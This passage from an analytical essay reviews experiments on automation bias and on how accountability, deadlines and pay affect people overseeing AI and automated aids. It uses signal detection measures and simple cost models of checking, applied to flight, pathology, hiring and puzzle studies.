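The counts are slightly inconsistent, since five, two and three make ten studies, not nine. More importantly, the experts differed from the crowd workers in knowledge as well as motivation. A doctor may reject a bad recommendation because they care about the patient or because they can see that the recommendation is wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can check now. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from stakes.

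Experts do show the bias on realistic material. Some pathologists, for example, gave up their own correct estimates for the AI's. But accountability may add less in a hospital or a cockpit than studies of students suggest. Physicians already know that they answer for their diagnoses, which could explain why a statement giving them full responsibility had no detectable effect. It is equally plausible that the statement was too weak to matter. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by promising some physicians a real interview about their cases, or by giving students the physicians' statement.

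Current research on AI advice is poorly suited to answering these questions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used novices.

### Catching more errors without judging any better

If accountability leads people to reject more wrong advice, they may have become better at recognising it, or they may be rejecting all advice more often. Errors on wrong advice would fall in both cases, so a study that counts only those errors can't distinguish between the two.

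Signal detection theory is a standard tool in psychology for studying how people tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose it as a framework for human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. For an overseer, wrong advice is the signal. The theory separates sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong advice from right advice, from response bias, which is a general readiness or reluctance to override.

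Calculating sensitivity requires two rates: the share of wrong advice that the overseer overrides, *H*, and the share of right advice that the overseer overrides, *F*. The usual measure is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An overseer who overrides wrong and right advice equally often has a *d′* of zero, however many errors that overseer catches.

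An invented example shows how much the rate of overriding right advice matters. An aid gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 6% are wrong. Before being held accountable, its overseers override 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. Afterwards, those rates rise to 80% and 20%. For simplicity, the example assumes that overriding wrong advice always produces a correct decision and overriding right advice always produces a wrong one.

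| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 940 | 94 | 188 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 882 | 800 |
| Total accuracy | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.53 | 1.68 |

Accountability would halve commission errors, from 24 to 12, but overseers would also reject 94 more good recommendations, nearly eight for each extra error they caught, and total accuracy would fall by 8.2 percentage points. A study that measured only commission errors would not detect this drop in accuracy.

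Overseers became much readier to override the aid but only slightly better at telling wrong advice from right. The usual measure of response bias, −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], is positive for someone reluctant to override, and here it fell from 0.51 to 0. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.53, overseers who raised their overrides of wrong advice to 80% would have overridden about 24% of right advice. They actually overrode 20%, so their sensitivity rose slightly.

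Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. The change raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 10 when the advice is right, so total accuracy improves only if the aid is wrong more than a third of the time. Suspicious overseers are still better, despite their lower accuracy, if following wrong advice does more than about eight times as much harm as overriding right advice. A missed cancer could well be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

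Total accuracy can mislead too. Someone who accepted all 1,000 recommendations without reading them would be right 94% of the time, more often than the overseers in either column. This is why Raees and Papangelis object to judging reliance by accuracy or by agreement with the AI alone. They call reliance appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

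The same invented rates suggest another explanation for the result of the combat experiment. Before accountability, overseers with an aid that is right 60% of the time would make errors on 22% of decisions, and those with an aid that is right 80% of the time would make errors on 16%. With accountability, both groups would make errors on 20%. The gap between the groups would disappear, as Shah and Bliss found, but one group would have improved by only two percentage points and the other would have got worse by four. Real students with a 60% aid would probably override it more than students with an 80% aid, so this example doesn't reconstruct what happened. But it shows that the gap could disappear even if accountability made people more suspicious and, on average, slightly less accurate.

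None of these experiments reports both rates. The five-group experiment counts errors of omission and commission, which by definition occur only when the aid fails. The abstract of the combat study combines all identification errors, and Wilkins's agent gave no advice that people could override. The hiring study reports how many applicants people chose correctly, but it doesn't separate applicants the dashboard misjudged from those it rated correctly.

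Records of verification can help distinguish greater sensitivity from indiscriminate distrust. Checking the underlying evidence gives an overseer information for telling wrong advice from right, which raises sensitivity in a way that suspicion alone does not. The students who expected to justify their accuracy in the flight task checked more, so indiscriminate distrust is a less likely explanation for their lower error rate. In the hiring study, however, responsibility had no detectable effect on checking or on the choices.

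Liu and Wu report how often physicians agreed with the AI and how often they revised a diagnosis, but not separately for right and wrong advice. Physicians with equal responsibility and physicians with the reminders revised their diagnoses about equally often, and initial accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet the physicians with reminders finished 22 percentage points more accurate, probably because they made better revisions. The experiment recorded each physician's first diagnosis, the AI's advice and the final diagnosis, so Liu and Wu could test this by splitting the cases according to whether the AI was right.

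## Answering for speed, and paying for speed or accuracy

Checking an aid takes time, so people under pressure to be quick give up more by checking. An employer can apply that pressure by setting a deadline, paying people more for finishing sooner, or making them justify how long they took. Discussions of "time pressure" often don't distinguish between these. Only the last is accountability, because a deadline or a bonus works without anyone having to explain anything. Researchers have also tested it the least. Most experiments on AI advice used a countdown or money, so they show more about how people respond to what they lose by checking than about how they respond to being questioned.

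### When a check is worth making

A simple model, invented here and not drawn from any study, makes the trade-off explicit. An overseer can either check a recommendation or accept it. The aid is wrong with probability *f*, and a check catches a wrong recommendation with probability *q*. An uncaught error costs the overseer *L*, and the check costs *c* in time, effort or lost pay. On average, checking pays when

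*f* × *q* × *L* > *c*

| Situation | *f* | *q* | *c* | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.06 | 0.9 | 1 | 18.5 |
| Time targets double the cost of a check | 0.06 | 0.9 | 2 | 37 |
| The aid improves, with no time targets | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 | 111 |
| The aid improves, with time targets | 0.01 | 0.9 | 2 | 222 |

The 6% error rate is close to that of the baseline flight experiment, where six of the aid's 94 directives were wrong.

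*L* is the overseer's own loss, which can be much smaller than the harm the error does. A radiologist who misses a tumour may lose nothing if nobody traces the error back, even though the patient may die. Making overseers answer for accuracy raises *L*, because a missed error now means an awkward conversation or worse. Making them answer for speed raises *c* and leaves *L* unchanged. The model therefore predicts the result of the five-group experiment, where students who expected to justify their speed checked less than students whom nobody was recording.

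Overseers can also respond to time pressure by checking badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced software developers who oversee coding agents use shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automated tests of individual parts of a program). Suppose such a shortcut costs 0.2 and catches 40% of errors, while a full check costs 1 and catches 90%. At a 6% error rate, the full check is worth its extra cost only if *L* exceeds about 27. If time targets double both costs, that threshold rises to 53, but the shortcut is still worthwhile for any *L* above 17. An overseer with an *L* of 40 would therefore switch from the full check to the shortcut when given these targets. The share of errors caught would fall from 90% to 40%, but a log that only counted checks would not show the change.

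The model rests on the doubtful assumption that overseers know roughly how often the aid is wrong and act on it. The students in the baseline experiment guessed that about 18% of the aid's directives were wrong. At that rate, a check is worthwhile once *L* exceeds about 6, but the students still followed most of the wrong directives. Either an error hardly mattered to them, which is plausible for students earning course credit, or they were not making this trade-off at all.

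### Why a better aid is harder to watch

The third row of the table is a version of an argument by the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, who held that people who rarely check a reliable aid may be behaving rationally. Someone watching several instruments has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that rarely needs it. Even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. Moray therefore argued that a researcher can't call an overseer complacent just for missing a failure, and must show that the overseer checked less often than the best schedule required.

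Overseers usually face questions about their checking after they miss a failure. An overseer who checks one recommendation in 20 may have chosen that rate sensibly and still have to explain why they skipped the one that was wrong.

However, the best monitoring rate does not always depend on reliability. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the optimal strategy for monitoring a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, and finds that it is the same however reliable the automation is. Measured against that strategy, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently.

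The two positions can be reconciled because the value of checking depends on both how often the aid is wrong and how much the overseer would lose from an uncaught error. In the invented model, an overseer who would lose 50 from an uncaught error should check an aid that is wrong 6% of the time but not one that is wrong 1% of the time. An overseer who would lose 200 should check both. Moray's defence of infrequent checking is therefore weakest when the overseer would lose the most from an uncaught error.

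Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox: as AI errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply. An organisation might then rationally delay adopting a better system, use it without human review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps reviewers vigilant.

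The invented model, though much cruder than a proper economic analysis, suggests one possible reason why the total bill would rise with a better aid even though each check takes no more effort. Suppose the employer cannot see who checks and can pay only for correct decisions. Someone who accepts everything is right 94% of the time with the worse aid and 99% of the time with the better one, so most of the money goes to decisions the aid got right anyway. To make checking worthwhile, the employer has to pay more than 18.5 per correct decision with the worse aid and more than 111 with the better one, the same thresholds as before. Over 1,000 decisions, that comes to about 18,400 with the worse aid and 111,000 with the better one, while the overseer's effort in checking is equivalent to 1,000 in either case. The employer could recover some of this by cutting basic pay, but only if there is enough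 basic pay to cut.

Paying for each error caught would be far cheaper. Overseers would catch 54 errors at 18.5 each with the worse aid and nine errors at 111 each with the better one, for a total of about 1,000 in each case. But the employer would need to find out which recommendations were wrong, and an employer who could do that cheaply would have little need for the overseer. In practice, many schemes pay for correct answers instead. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues identify prevailing incentive structures as one cause of over-reliance on AI.

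Wharton's most practical suggestion is to prefer an aid with predictable weaknesses over one that is equally reliable at everything. The model supports this. If an aid is wrong 1% of the time overall but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of cases, the error rate in those cases is 10%. Checking those cases is worthwhile once *L* exceeds 11, and the overseer can leave the rest unchecked.

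I am less convinced by Wharton's claim that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Someone who would be ashamed to miss an error already has a large *L*, whatever the employer pays. The number of overseers like that depends on the people themselves and cannot be derived from a theory of pay.

### Working against a clock

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a deadline with no bonus for speed. They were studying what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave 485 people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. About half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time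 limit.

| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the chatbot was unavailable | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct when the chatbot was available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The deadline made people less accurate, but there is little sign that it did so by making them trust the chatbot more. Accuracy fell by 13 percentage points when the chatbot was available and by 14 when it wasn't. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the deadline as without it. They followed its right answers less often with the deadline, but the deadline's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Some of the fall may come from people running out of time, since Shaw and Nave marked unanswered puzzles as wrong.

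A chatbot also differs from the aids in the flight task and the hiring dashboard, which showed their advice automatically. Typing a question and reading the reply takes up some of the 30 seconds, so the deadline made it harder to get advice as well as to check it. Participants used the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles with the deadline and 53.9% without it. A deadline might increase reliance more when the aid's answer is already on the screen.

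The pathologists described earlier, who estimated tumour cells with an AI's help, were in that situation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of them did half the images with a 10-second countdown. The AI led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 cases, 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

When they did make this mistake, their estimates missed the true share by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, though. With 19 cases in each condition and a standard deviation of around 20 points, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a gap of 8 could easily be chance.

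There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Giving the AI more weight was a reasonable response to having only ten seconds to judge an image, because the pathologists' own estimates became less accurate. Without the AI's help, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI's help, the error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2.

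Earlier research on deadlines is mixed too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which people relied on it less when time was critical. Deadlines reliably worsen people's own judgement, but whether they also worsen oversight seems to depend on how long the aid takes to use and to check, and on how good it is.

### Paying people to be fast, or to be right

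Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared several payment schemes in one experiment. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was right about half of the 24 reviews. Each participant worked under all three of these schemes, with eight reviews under each:

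- $0.50 for each correct answer
- $0.50 for each correct answer, and a loss of $0.80 for each wrong one
- $0.50 for each correct answer given within 30 seconds

Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw highlighting on the words that influenced it, or an explanation written by ChatGPT.

The timed bonus did the most harm. Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. The timed bonus significantly reduced both when the advice came with written explanations. It also reduced both with highlighting, though less clearly. With no explanation, it made little difference to how often people switched to correct advice, but they resisted incorrect advice less often. One participant admitted to going along with the AI when timed.

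Participants averaged 20 seconds per review under the timed bonus and 30 under the ordinary one. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse performance to rushing, since people had ten seconds to spare on average. Rushing may be the cause, but the averages don't establish it. If people normally average 30 seconds, many of their decisions take longer, and cutting those short would lower the average even if nobody hurried the rest. The scheme also combined a visible timer with a bonus that expired, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the money.

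The penalty raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. People spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the advice came with no explanation or a written one, they were somewhat less likely to stick to a correct answer.

In the model's terms, the penalty raised *L* but could do little to change *q*. People can barely tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with a success rate of about 55%. Participants tried harder when the stakes were higher, but the extra effort turned up nothing useful because they had nothing independent to check the AI against. They could only reread the review, whereas a pilot who doubts a warning can look at the altimeter.

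Shaw and Nave had more success offering money in another experiment with the same kind of puzzles. About half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the chatbot was unavailable | 42.4% | 64.2% |
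| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |

People rejected more wrong answers and also accepted more right ones, so they had not merely become more suspicious. Sensitivity, calculated from these overall rates, rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. Schemes to reduce automation bias should aim for this kind of improvement. But participants who consulted the chatbot still followed it on 58% of the puzzles it got wrong.

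Nobody knows how much of this effect came from the money. Feedback alone could have helped, because it shows people that the chatbot is sometimes wrong and helps them learn which kinds of answer to distrust. Haduong and Smith gave no feedback after the practice items, and their penalty did not improve accuracy. That hints that feedback mattered more than pay, but the tasks also differed. Thinking for another minute usually helps someone solve a reasoning puzzle, but it doesn't help them judge a hotel review.

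*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, tested pay without feedback, among other things. Its 2,784 participants reviewed figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors in them. Participants could check every figure against the original table, which was on the same screen. Half of them were offered a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%.

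The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was a weak incentive, because an average participant could expect to gain only about 7.5 pence from it on top of a fixed payment of £1.95. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best. Participants caught 82% of planted errors that involved garbled digits but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bonus may persuade people to compare numbers more carefully, but it doesn't give them the knowledge of carbon accounting they need to catch the second kind of error.

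Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree with the AI. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors. But they also made fewer false corrections, so they were no less accurate overall (68%, compared with 66% for the others). This small advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between participants.

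So the typing requirement made people less willing to disagree, whether or not they had reason to. It added effort to disagreeing with the aid, but not to checking its figures or accepting them. A rule that overseers must write a justification when they overrule the aid, but not when they follow it, would do the same. Such a rule sounds like accountability and may well reduce needless overrides, but it would also give a tired overseer a reason to let a doubtful recommendation through.

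Most of these participants were online workers paid a fixed sum for the task, so even the groups with no timer had some incentive to hurry, since finishing sooner raised their hourly earnings. Salaried employees have less reason to rush unless someone tracks how much work they complete.

### Having to justify one's speed

None of these later experiments asked people to explain how long they had taken, so the speed group in the five-group experiment is still the most direct evidence. It doesn't show whether the interview or just the emphasis on speed reduced checking. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have registered an experiment, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, that varies the penalty for wrong answers. It is unlikely to answer that question, because its main hypotheses concern how many tasks people attempt with AI and how much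 they would pay to use it.

Having to justify one's speed might do less harm than a deadline, because a manager may accept a good reason for a delay, while a deadline applies regardless. An overseer who took two minutes over a 30-second decision could explain that the gauge contradicted the aid. Overseers who trust their manager to accept that explanation can check the gauge without fear of being penalized, but they have every reason to skip the check if they expect the manager to look only at their average time. The students in the speed group would have had a chance to explain themselves, but they may have assumed that the interviewer wanted fast responses and would not care why some were slow.

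Workplace targets usually combine several of these pressures. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in clinical practice comes from the number of cases, whereas their participants faced a countdown on each image. The difference could matter a good deal, because an overseer who finishes before a countdown ends has nothing else to do and might as well check, while one with a queue of cases always takes time from the next case by checking. A weekly meeting about throughput would add accountability for speed to a workload that already discourages checking.

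Speed is also easier to judge than accuracy in any such meeting, because the computer records how long every decision took, while most errors come to light late or never. If only one uncaught error in 20 comes back to the overseer, the penalty for that one has to be 20 times as large to have the same effect. At the starting point in the table, the required penalty rises from 18.5 to 370, or to about 740 if time targets also double the cost of a check. An employer can therefore tell staff that speed and accuracy matter equally but unintentionally hold them accountable almost entirely for speed.

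## Feeling accountable: the pilot study and what it can show

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick demanded an account from airline pilots, much like the one demanded from students in the five-group experiment. The demand seemed to affect the students, but it had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

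If feeling accountable caused pilots to check more, employers should try to produce that feeling, and a formal demand for accountability may not be enough. But if careful pilots tend to feel accountable because they are careful, making a careless pilot feel accountable might not lead to more checking.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

The 25 participants were professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

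The researchers planted three failures that no alert announced. The automation failed to load a new altitude, failed to carry out a change of heading, and loaded the wrong radio frequency. Pilots could spot each failure on their other displays, but on average they missed about 55%. Students in the baseline flight experiment missed 41% of unannounced events. The tasks were too different to compare the two rates meaningfully, but years of flying clearly did not keep the pilots from missing failures.

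To test for commission errors, the researchers programmed the engine-warning display to report a fire that did not exist. Before the flight, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Every pilot shut down the engine (Aviation Today reports "virtually all"). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

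False memories explain the mismatch better than the idea that ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a healthy engine. The pilots rejected that reasoning in their own answers. Sixty-seven percent of them remembered seeing other signs of fire, which had not been there. A pilot with that memory would see no conflict between the rule and the shutdown.

This complicates efforts to improve oversight by interviewing overseers about how they reached a decision. Most of these pilots could have sincerely and convincingly claimed that they had confirmed the fire, and only a recording of the displays would have revealed the mistake.

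### The demand had no clear effect, but the feeling went with fewer errors

The researchers imposed accountability demands on some pilots and not on others. When this made no significant difference, they examined the pilots' self-reports. Pilots who reported an internalized sense of accountability for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors.

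That difference in errors must have come almost entirely from the unannounced failures, because if every pilot shut down the engine after the false warning, those who felt accountable did too. Pilots who felt accountable monitored better, but there is no sign that feeling accountable protected them from shutting down the engine, the most dramatic error in the study. The students who had to answer for accuracy, by contrast, made fewer errors of both kinds.

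The two conference reports from 1996 should not count as replications. Mosier and colleagues and Burdick and colleagues each found the same link in two samples, but one sample is almost certainly the pilots from the 1998 study, and the other looks like the students from the five-group experiment.

The early reports also make accountability sound more effective than the 1998 study does. Burdick and colleagues called it a "debiasing" intervention, which suggests something an employer could apply, but their result concerns people who perceived themselves as accountable. Neither abstract mentions that imposing accountability on the pilots had made no significant difference.

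### Why the demand may have failed

Airline pilots already answer to their employer and a regulator, and are responsible for the lives of everyone on board, so an interview with a researcher adds little. This is probably the most natural explanation of the null result, but the pilots can't all have felt strongly accountable, because the study compared those who felt more accountable with those who felt less. More plausibly, they arrived with settled feelings of accountability, strong in some and weak in others, and the instruction changed few of them.

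Alternatively, the demand for accountability may have been too weak. The researchers could not suspend a pilot's licence or even complain to the airline. The students' interview carried no penalty either, so a lack of consequences can't be the whole explanation. But pilots may care less than students about an experimenter's opinion.

The sample was also very small. If pilots had a 55% chance of missing each of the three failures, and the failures were independent, the number missed per pilot would have a standard deviation of about 0.86. With 25 pilots split into groups of 12 and 13, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups differed by at least about one missed failure per pilot. The demand would have had to eliminate more than half the omission errors for the study to be reasonably likely to detect its effect.

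In a small sample, the demand could seem useless even if feeling accountable does reduce errors. Suppose that feeling accountable prevents one missed failure per pilot, and that the demand raises the share of pilots who feel accountable from 40% to 60%. Pilots facing the demand would then miss an average of only 0.2 fewer failures than pilots without it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 pilots in each group. But a study of 25 pilots could fairly often detect the full difference of one failure between pilots who feel accountable and pilots who do not.

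The explanations differ in what they predict about the pilots' feelings, so comparing how accountable each group felt would help to choose between them:

| Explanation of the null result | Felt accountability with the demand, compared with no demand | What a larger study would find |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots already had settled feelings | About the same | Still little effect from any demand by a researcher |
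| The demand was too weak | About the same | Little effect from this demand, more from a stronger one |
| The sample was too small | Higher | Fewer errors among pilots facing the demand |

The table leaves out the possibility that the demand changed the pilots' feelings but that feelings do not affect errors. The hiring experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because its instruction about responsibility changed how people explained their checking but had no detectable effect on how much they checked.

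A demand can also make people feel accountable in an unhelpful way. In other research, pilots who answered to their supervisors were less inclined, after a near miss, to think about what they could have done differently.

### Careful pilots and hindsight

As with the students in the 1996 reports, the pilots who felt accountable may also have been more conscientious. They may have been more experienced or more suspicious of computers, and any of these traits could have made them check more. Aviation Today's article suggests further research into whether some people are innately more vigilant than others. Innately vigilant people might well describe themselves as accountable too.

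An invented example shows how large a difference this could produce. Half of a group of pilots are careful and miss one failure in three, while the rest miss two in three. Feeling accountable has no effect on anyone's errors, but 80% of the careful pilots report the feeling and only 20% of the others do. Pilots who report it will miss an average of 1.2 failures in three, and pilots who do not will miss 1.8. A researcher would see a third fewer omission errors among the pilots who felt accountable, even though making the others feel accountable would not reduce their errors.

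If the researchers asked about accountability after the flight, catching failures may also have made pilots feel more accountable. A pilot who noticed and corrected the automation's failure to load an altitude would have been vividly reminded that they were in charge, while one who noticed nothing would have had no such reminder. The false memories of fire signs show how readily these pilots reconstructed events to fit what they had done.

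A link found after the main comparison has failed may also be due to chance, because researchers can test several questionnaire answers. If five answers had no connection with errors or with each other, the chance that at least one would still appear significant at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The accounts of the study differ on what the pilots felt accountable for. It was "accuracy or performance" in one 1996 report, strategies of using the automation in the other, and both performance and strategies in 1998. This is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that the researchers chose the wording because it gave a significant result.

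Still, the link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors is psychologically plausible, and the pilots who felt accountable also checked more, which makes luck or skill a less likely explanation. But a careful temperament would explain the extra checking just as well as feeling accountable would, so the checking does not show whether the feeling or the carefulness came first.

### Leaving responsibility to the aid

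The opposite of feeling accountable is feeling that the machine has taken over responsibility. In the baseline flight experiment, Skitka asked the students with the monitoring aid how strongly they agreed that it "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the waypoints. Students who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors of both kinds.

| Students' view of the aid (N = 39) | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
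|---|---|---|
| It let them off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| It helped them respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| It often gave inappropriate directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |

These are strong correlations for a questionnaire, though a sample of 39 students is too small to estimate them precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between off-loading and omission errors runs from about 0.14 to 0.66, and the interval for commission errors runs from about 0.43 to 0.81. The intervals overlap considerably, so the table is weak evidence that off-loading is more strongly linked to following wrong directives than to missing events.

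The wording of the question is a bigger problem. A student who pressed whichever button the aid recommended could truthfully agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges. Their answer would describe the behaviour that produced the errors without showing what caused it.

The bottom row of the table shows how behaviour can shape such answers. Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the same report show the opposite, that students who thought it was often wrong made fewer. Distrust may have protected them, but it is just as likely that students who watched the gauges caught the aid's mistakes and so knew that it made them. These students would also have been less inclined to say they had handed the job over.

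Researchers have also found the link between responsibility and errors when people get advice from modern AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After each judgement, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers had tampered with the data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation of which features of the car had influenced the verdict.

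Afterwards, participants rated how responsible the AI was for the decisions. Those who assigned it more responsibility had more often abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong verdict. The coefficient was 0.327 after controlling for trust in the AI and how transparent it seemed. Matschak and colleagues reason that people think carefully when they expect to defend a decision, and that treating the AI as responsible reduces the pressure to do so. In the earlier model of checking, treating the AI as responsible lowers *L*, the overseer's own loss from an uncaught error.

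Matschak and colleagues found no significant link between giving the AI responsibility and switching to correct advice after allowing for the same factors. This suggests that giving the AI responsibility makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, but the simple correlations support this less clearly. Giving the AI responsibility correlated at 0.32 with harmful switches and at 0.19 with helpful ones. With 200 people, both correlations are statistically significant, but the difference between them is not. People who gave the AI more responsibility may simply have deferred to it more, whether it was right or wrong.

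The experiment randomly assigned the explanations but not how responsible participants felt, so it has the same weakness as the pilot study. Participants never learned how well they had done, so they could not have been blaming the AI for mistakes they knew about. But they could remember how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's, and someone who had done so repeatedly might reasonably conclude that the AI had made the decisions.

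Comparisons between professions are weaker evidence still. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could then change their answers after receiving advice. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by an AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

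The study cannot show whether this gap comes from a military culture in which people expect to answer for their decisions, because the researchers neither varied nor measured accountability and the groups differed in many other ways. The cadets knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. Since guessing would score about 50%, many members of the public had little reason to prefer their own judgement to the advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but that adjustment cannot separate the effect of accountability from that of the rest of a military education.

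### How an outside demand comes to be felt

An organisation cannot issue a feeling, but it can change the circumstances that tend to produce one. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015), in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, studied how to discourage employees from looking at confidential records without permission. They proposed four ways in which a computer system can make its users feel accountable:

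- Identifiability, which is knowing that others can connect an action to the person who took it
- Awareness of monitoring, such as knowing that the system logs each action
- Expected evaluation, which is believing that somebody will judge the action
- Social presence, or a sense that other people are there

Their evidence comes from people's reports of what they would intend to do in scenarios, so we can learn little from it about how well people watch a gauge. Avoiding a forbidden file can also take a single decision, while a pilot has to keep looking at the altimeter for hours. The list is still useful because it breaks "accountability" into parts that an experimenter can add or remove.

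It also helps to explain why a demand for justification might affect students more than pilots. The unaccountable students believed nobody was recording their performance, so they differed from the accountable students in whether they felt monitored as well as in whether they expected to be evaluated. A professional pilot in a research simulator is likely to feel identifiable and observed whatever the instructions say, so the demand probably changes less for pilots.

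However, the list does not account for an overseer who knows that the system logs every action under their name and that a manager will review the log, but still regards the review as a formality. Kupfer and colleagues observe that accountability often comes from laws and organisations, while people can take on responsibility by themselves. The pilots' "internalized" accountability may have been closer to responsibility, a sense that the flight was theirs to look after. If so, more logs and reviews might not strengthen it.

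### Separating the demand from the feeling

Several years before the pilot study, Larry Marcy tried to vary internal and external accountability independently in a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *Accountability of the Decision Maker* (1990). The thesis examined how people look for information when deciding which employees to dismiss. Participants had no automated aid. They worked under either strong or no external accountability, and either strong or no internal accountability. Some rated the employees and others chose between them.

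Neither kind of accountability had a significant effect by itself, but each seemed to influence how people searched, depending on whether they were rating or choosing. The effects involving external accountability were on the pattern of the search, such as whether people looked up the same amount of information about each employee, and those involving internal accountability were on how long people spent.

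If that difference is real, counting checks could hide it. Two overseers might open the same number of screens even if one worked evenly through everything a reviewer might ask about and the other spent longer on a reading that seemed odd. But the evidence for the difference is thin. Marcy tested several measures of search and found no overall effects, so the few significant interactions could be chance.

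Marcy also suspected that the form of the task could itself create a sense of internal accountability. An interface might apply this idea by asking overseers to record their own assessment before it shows them the aid's. They could then regard the decision as theirs even if no one threatened to question them. But they would also have had to look at the evidence first, so fewer errors would not prove that the feeling of accountability was the cause.

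A more basic difficulty in manipulating internal accountability is that telling participants to hold themselves to a high standard is itself an external demand. Participants may comply because the experimenter seems to care. Experimenters can randomly assign who receives the instruction, but not who feels accountable.

An experiment could work within this limit by randomly assigning some of the pilots to face a strong demand, such as a named reviewer who will go through the flight recording with them. Before take-off, when the pilots could not yet know how well they would do, researchers would ask all of them how accountable they felt. Both groups would be given the same priorities, so that they differed in the demand but not in what they had been told to concentrate on.

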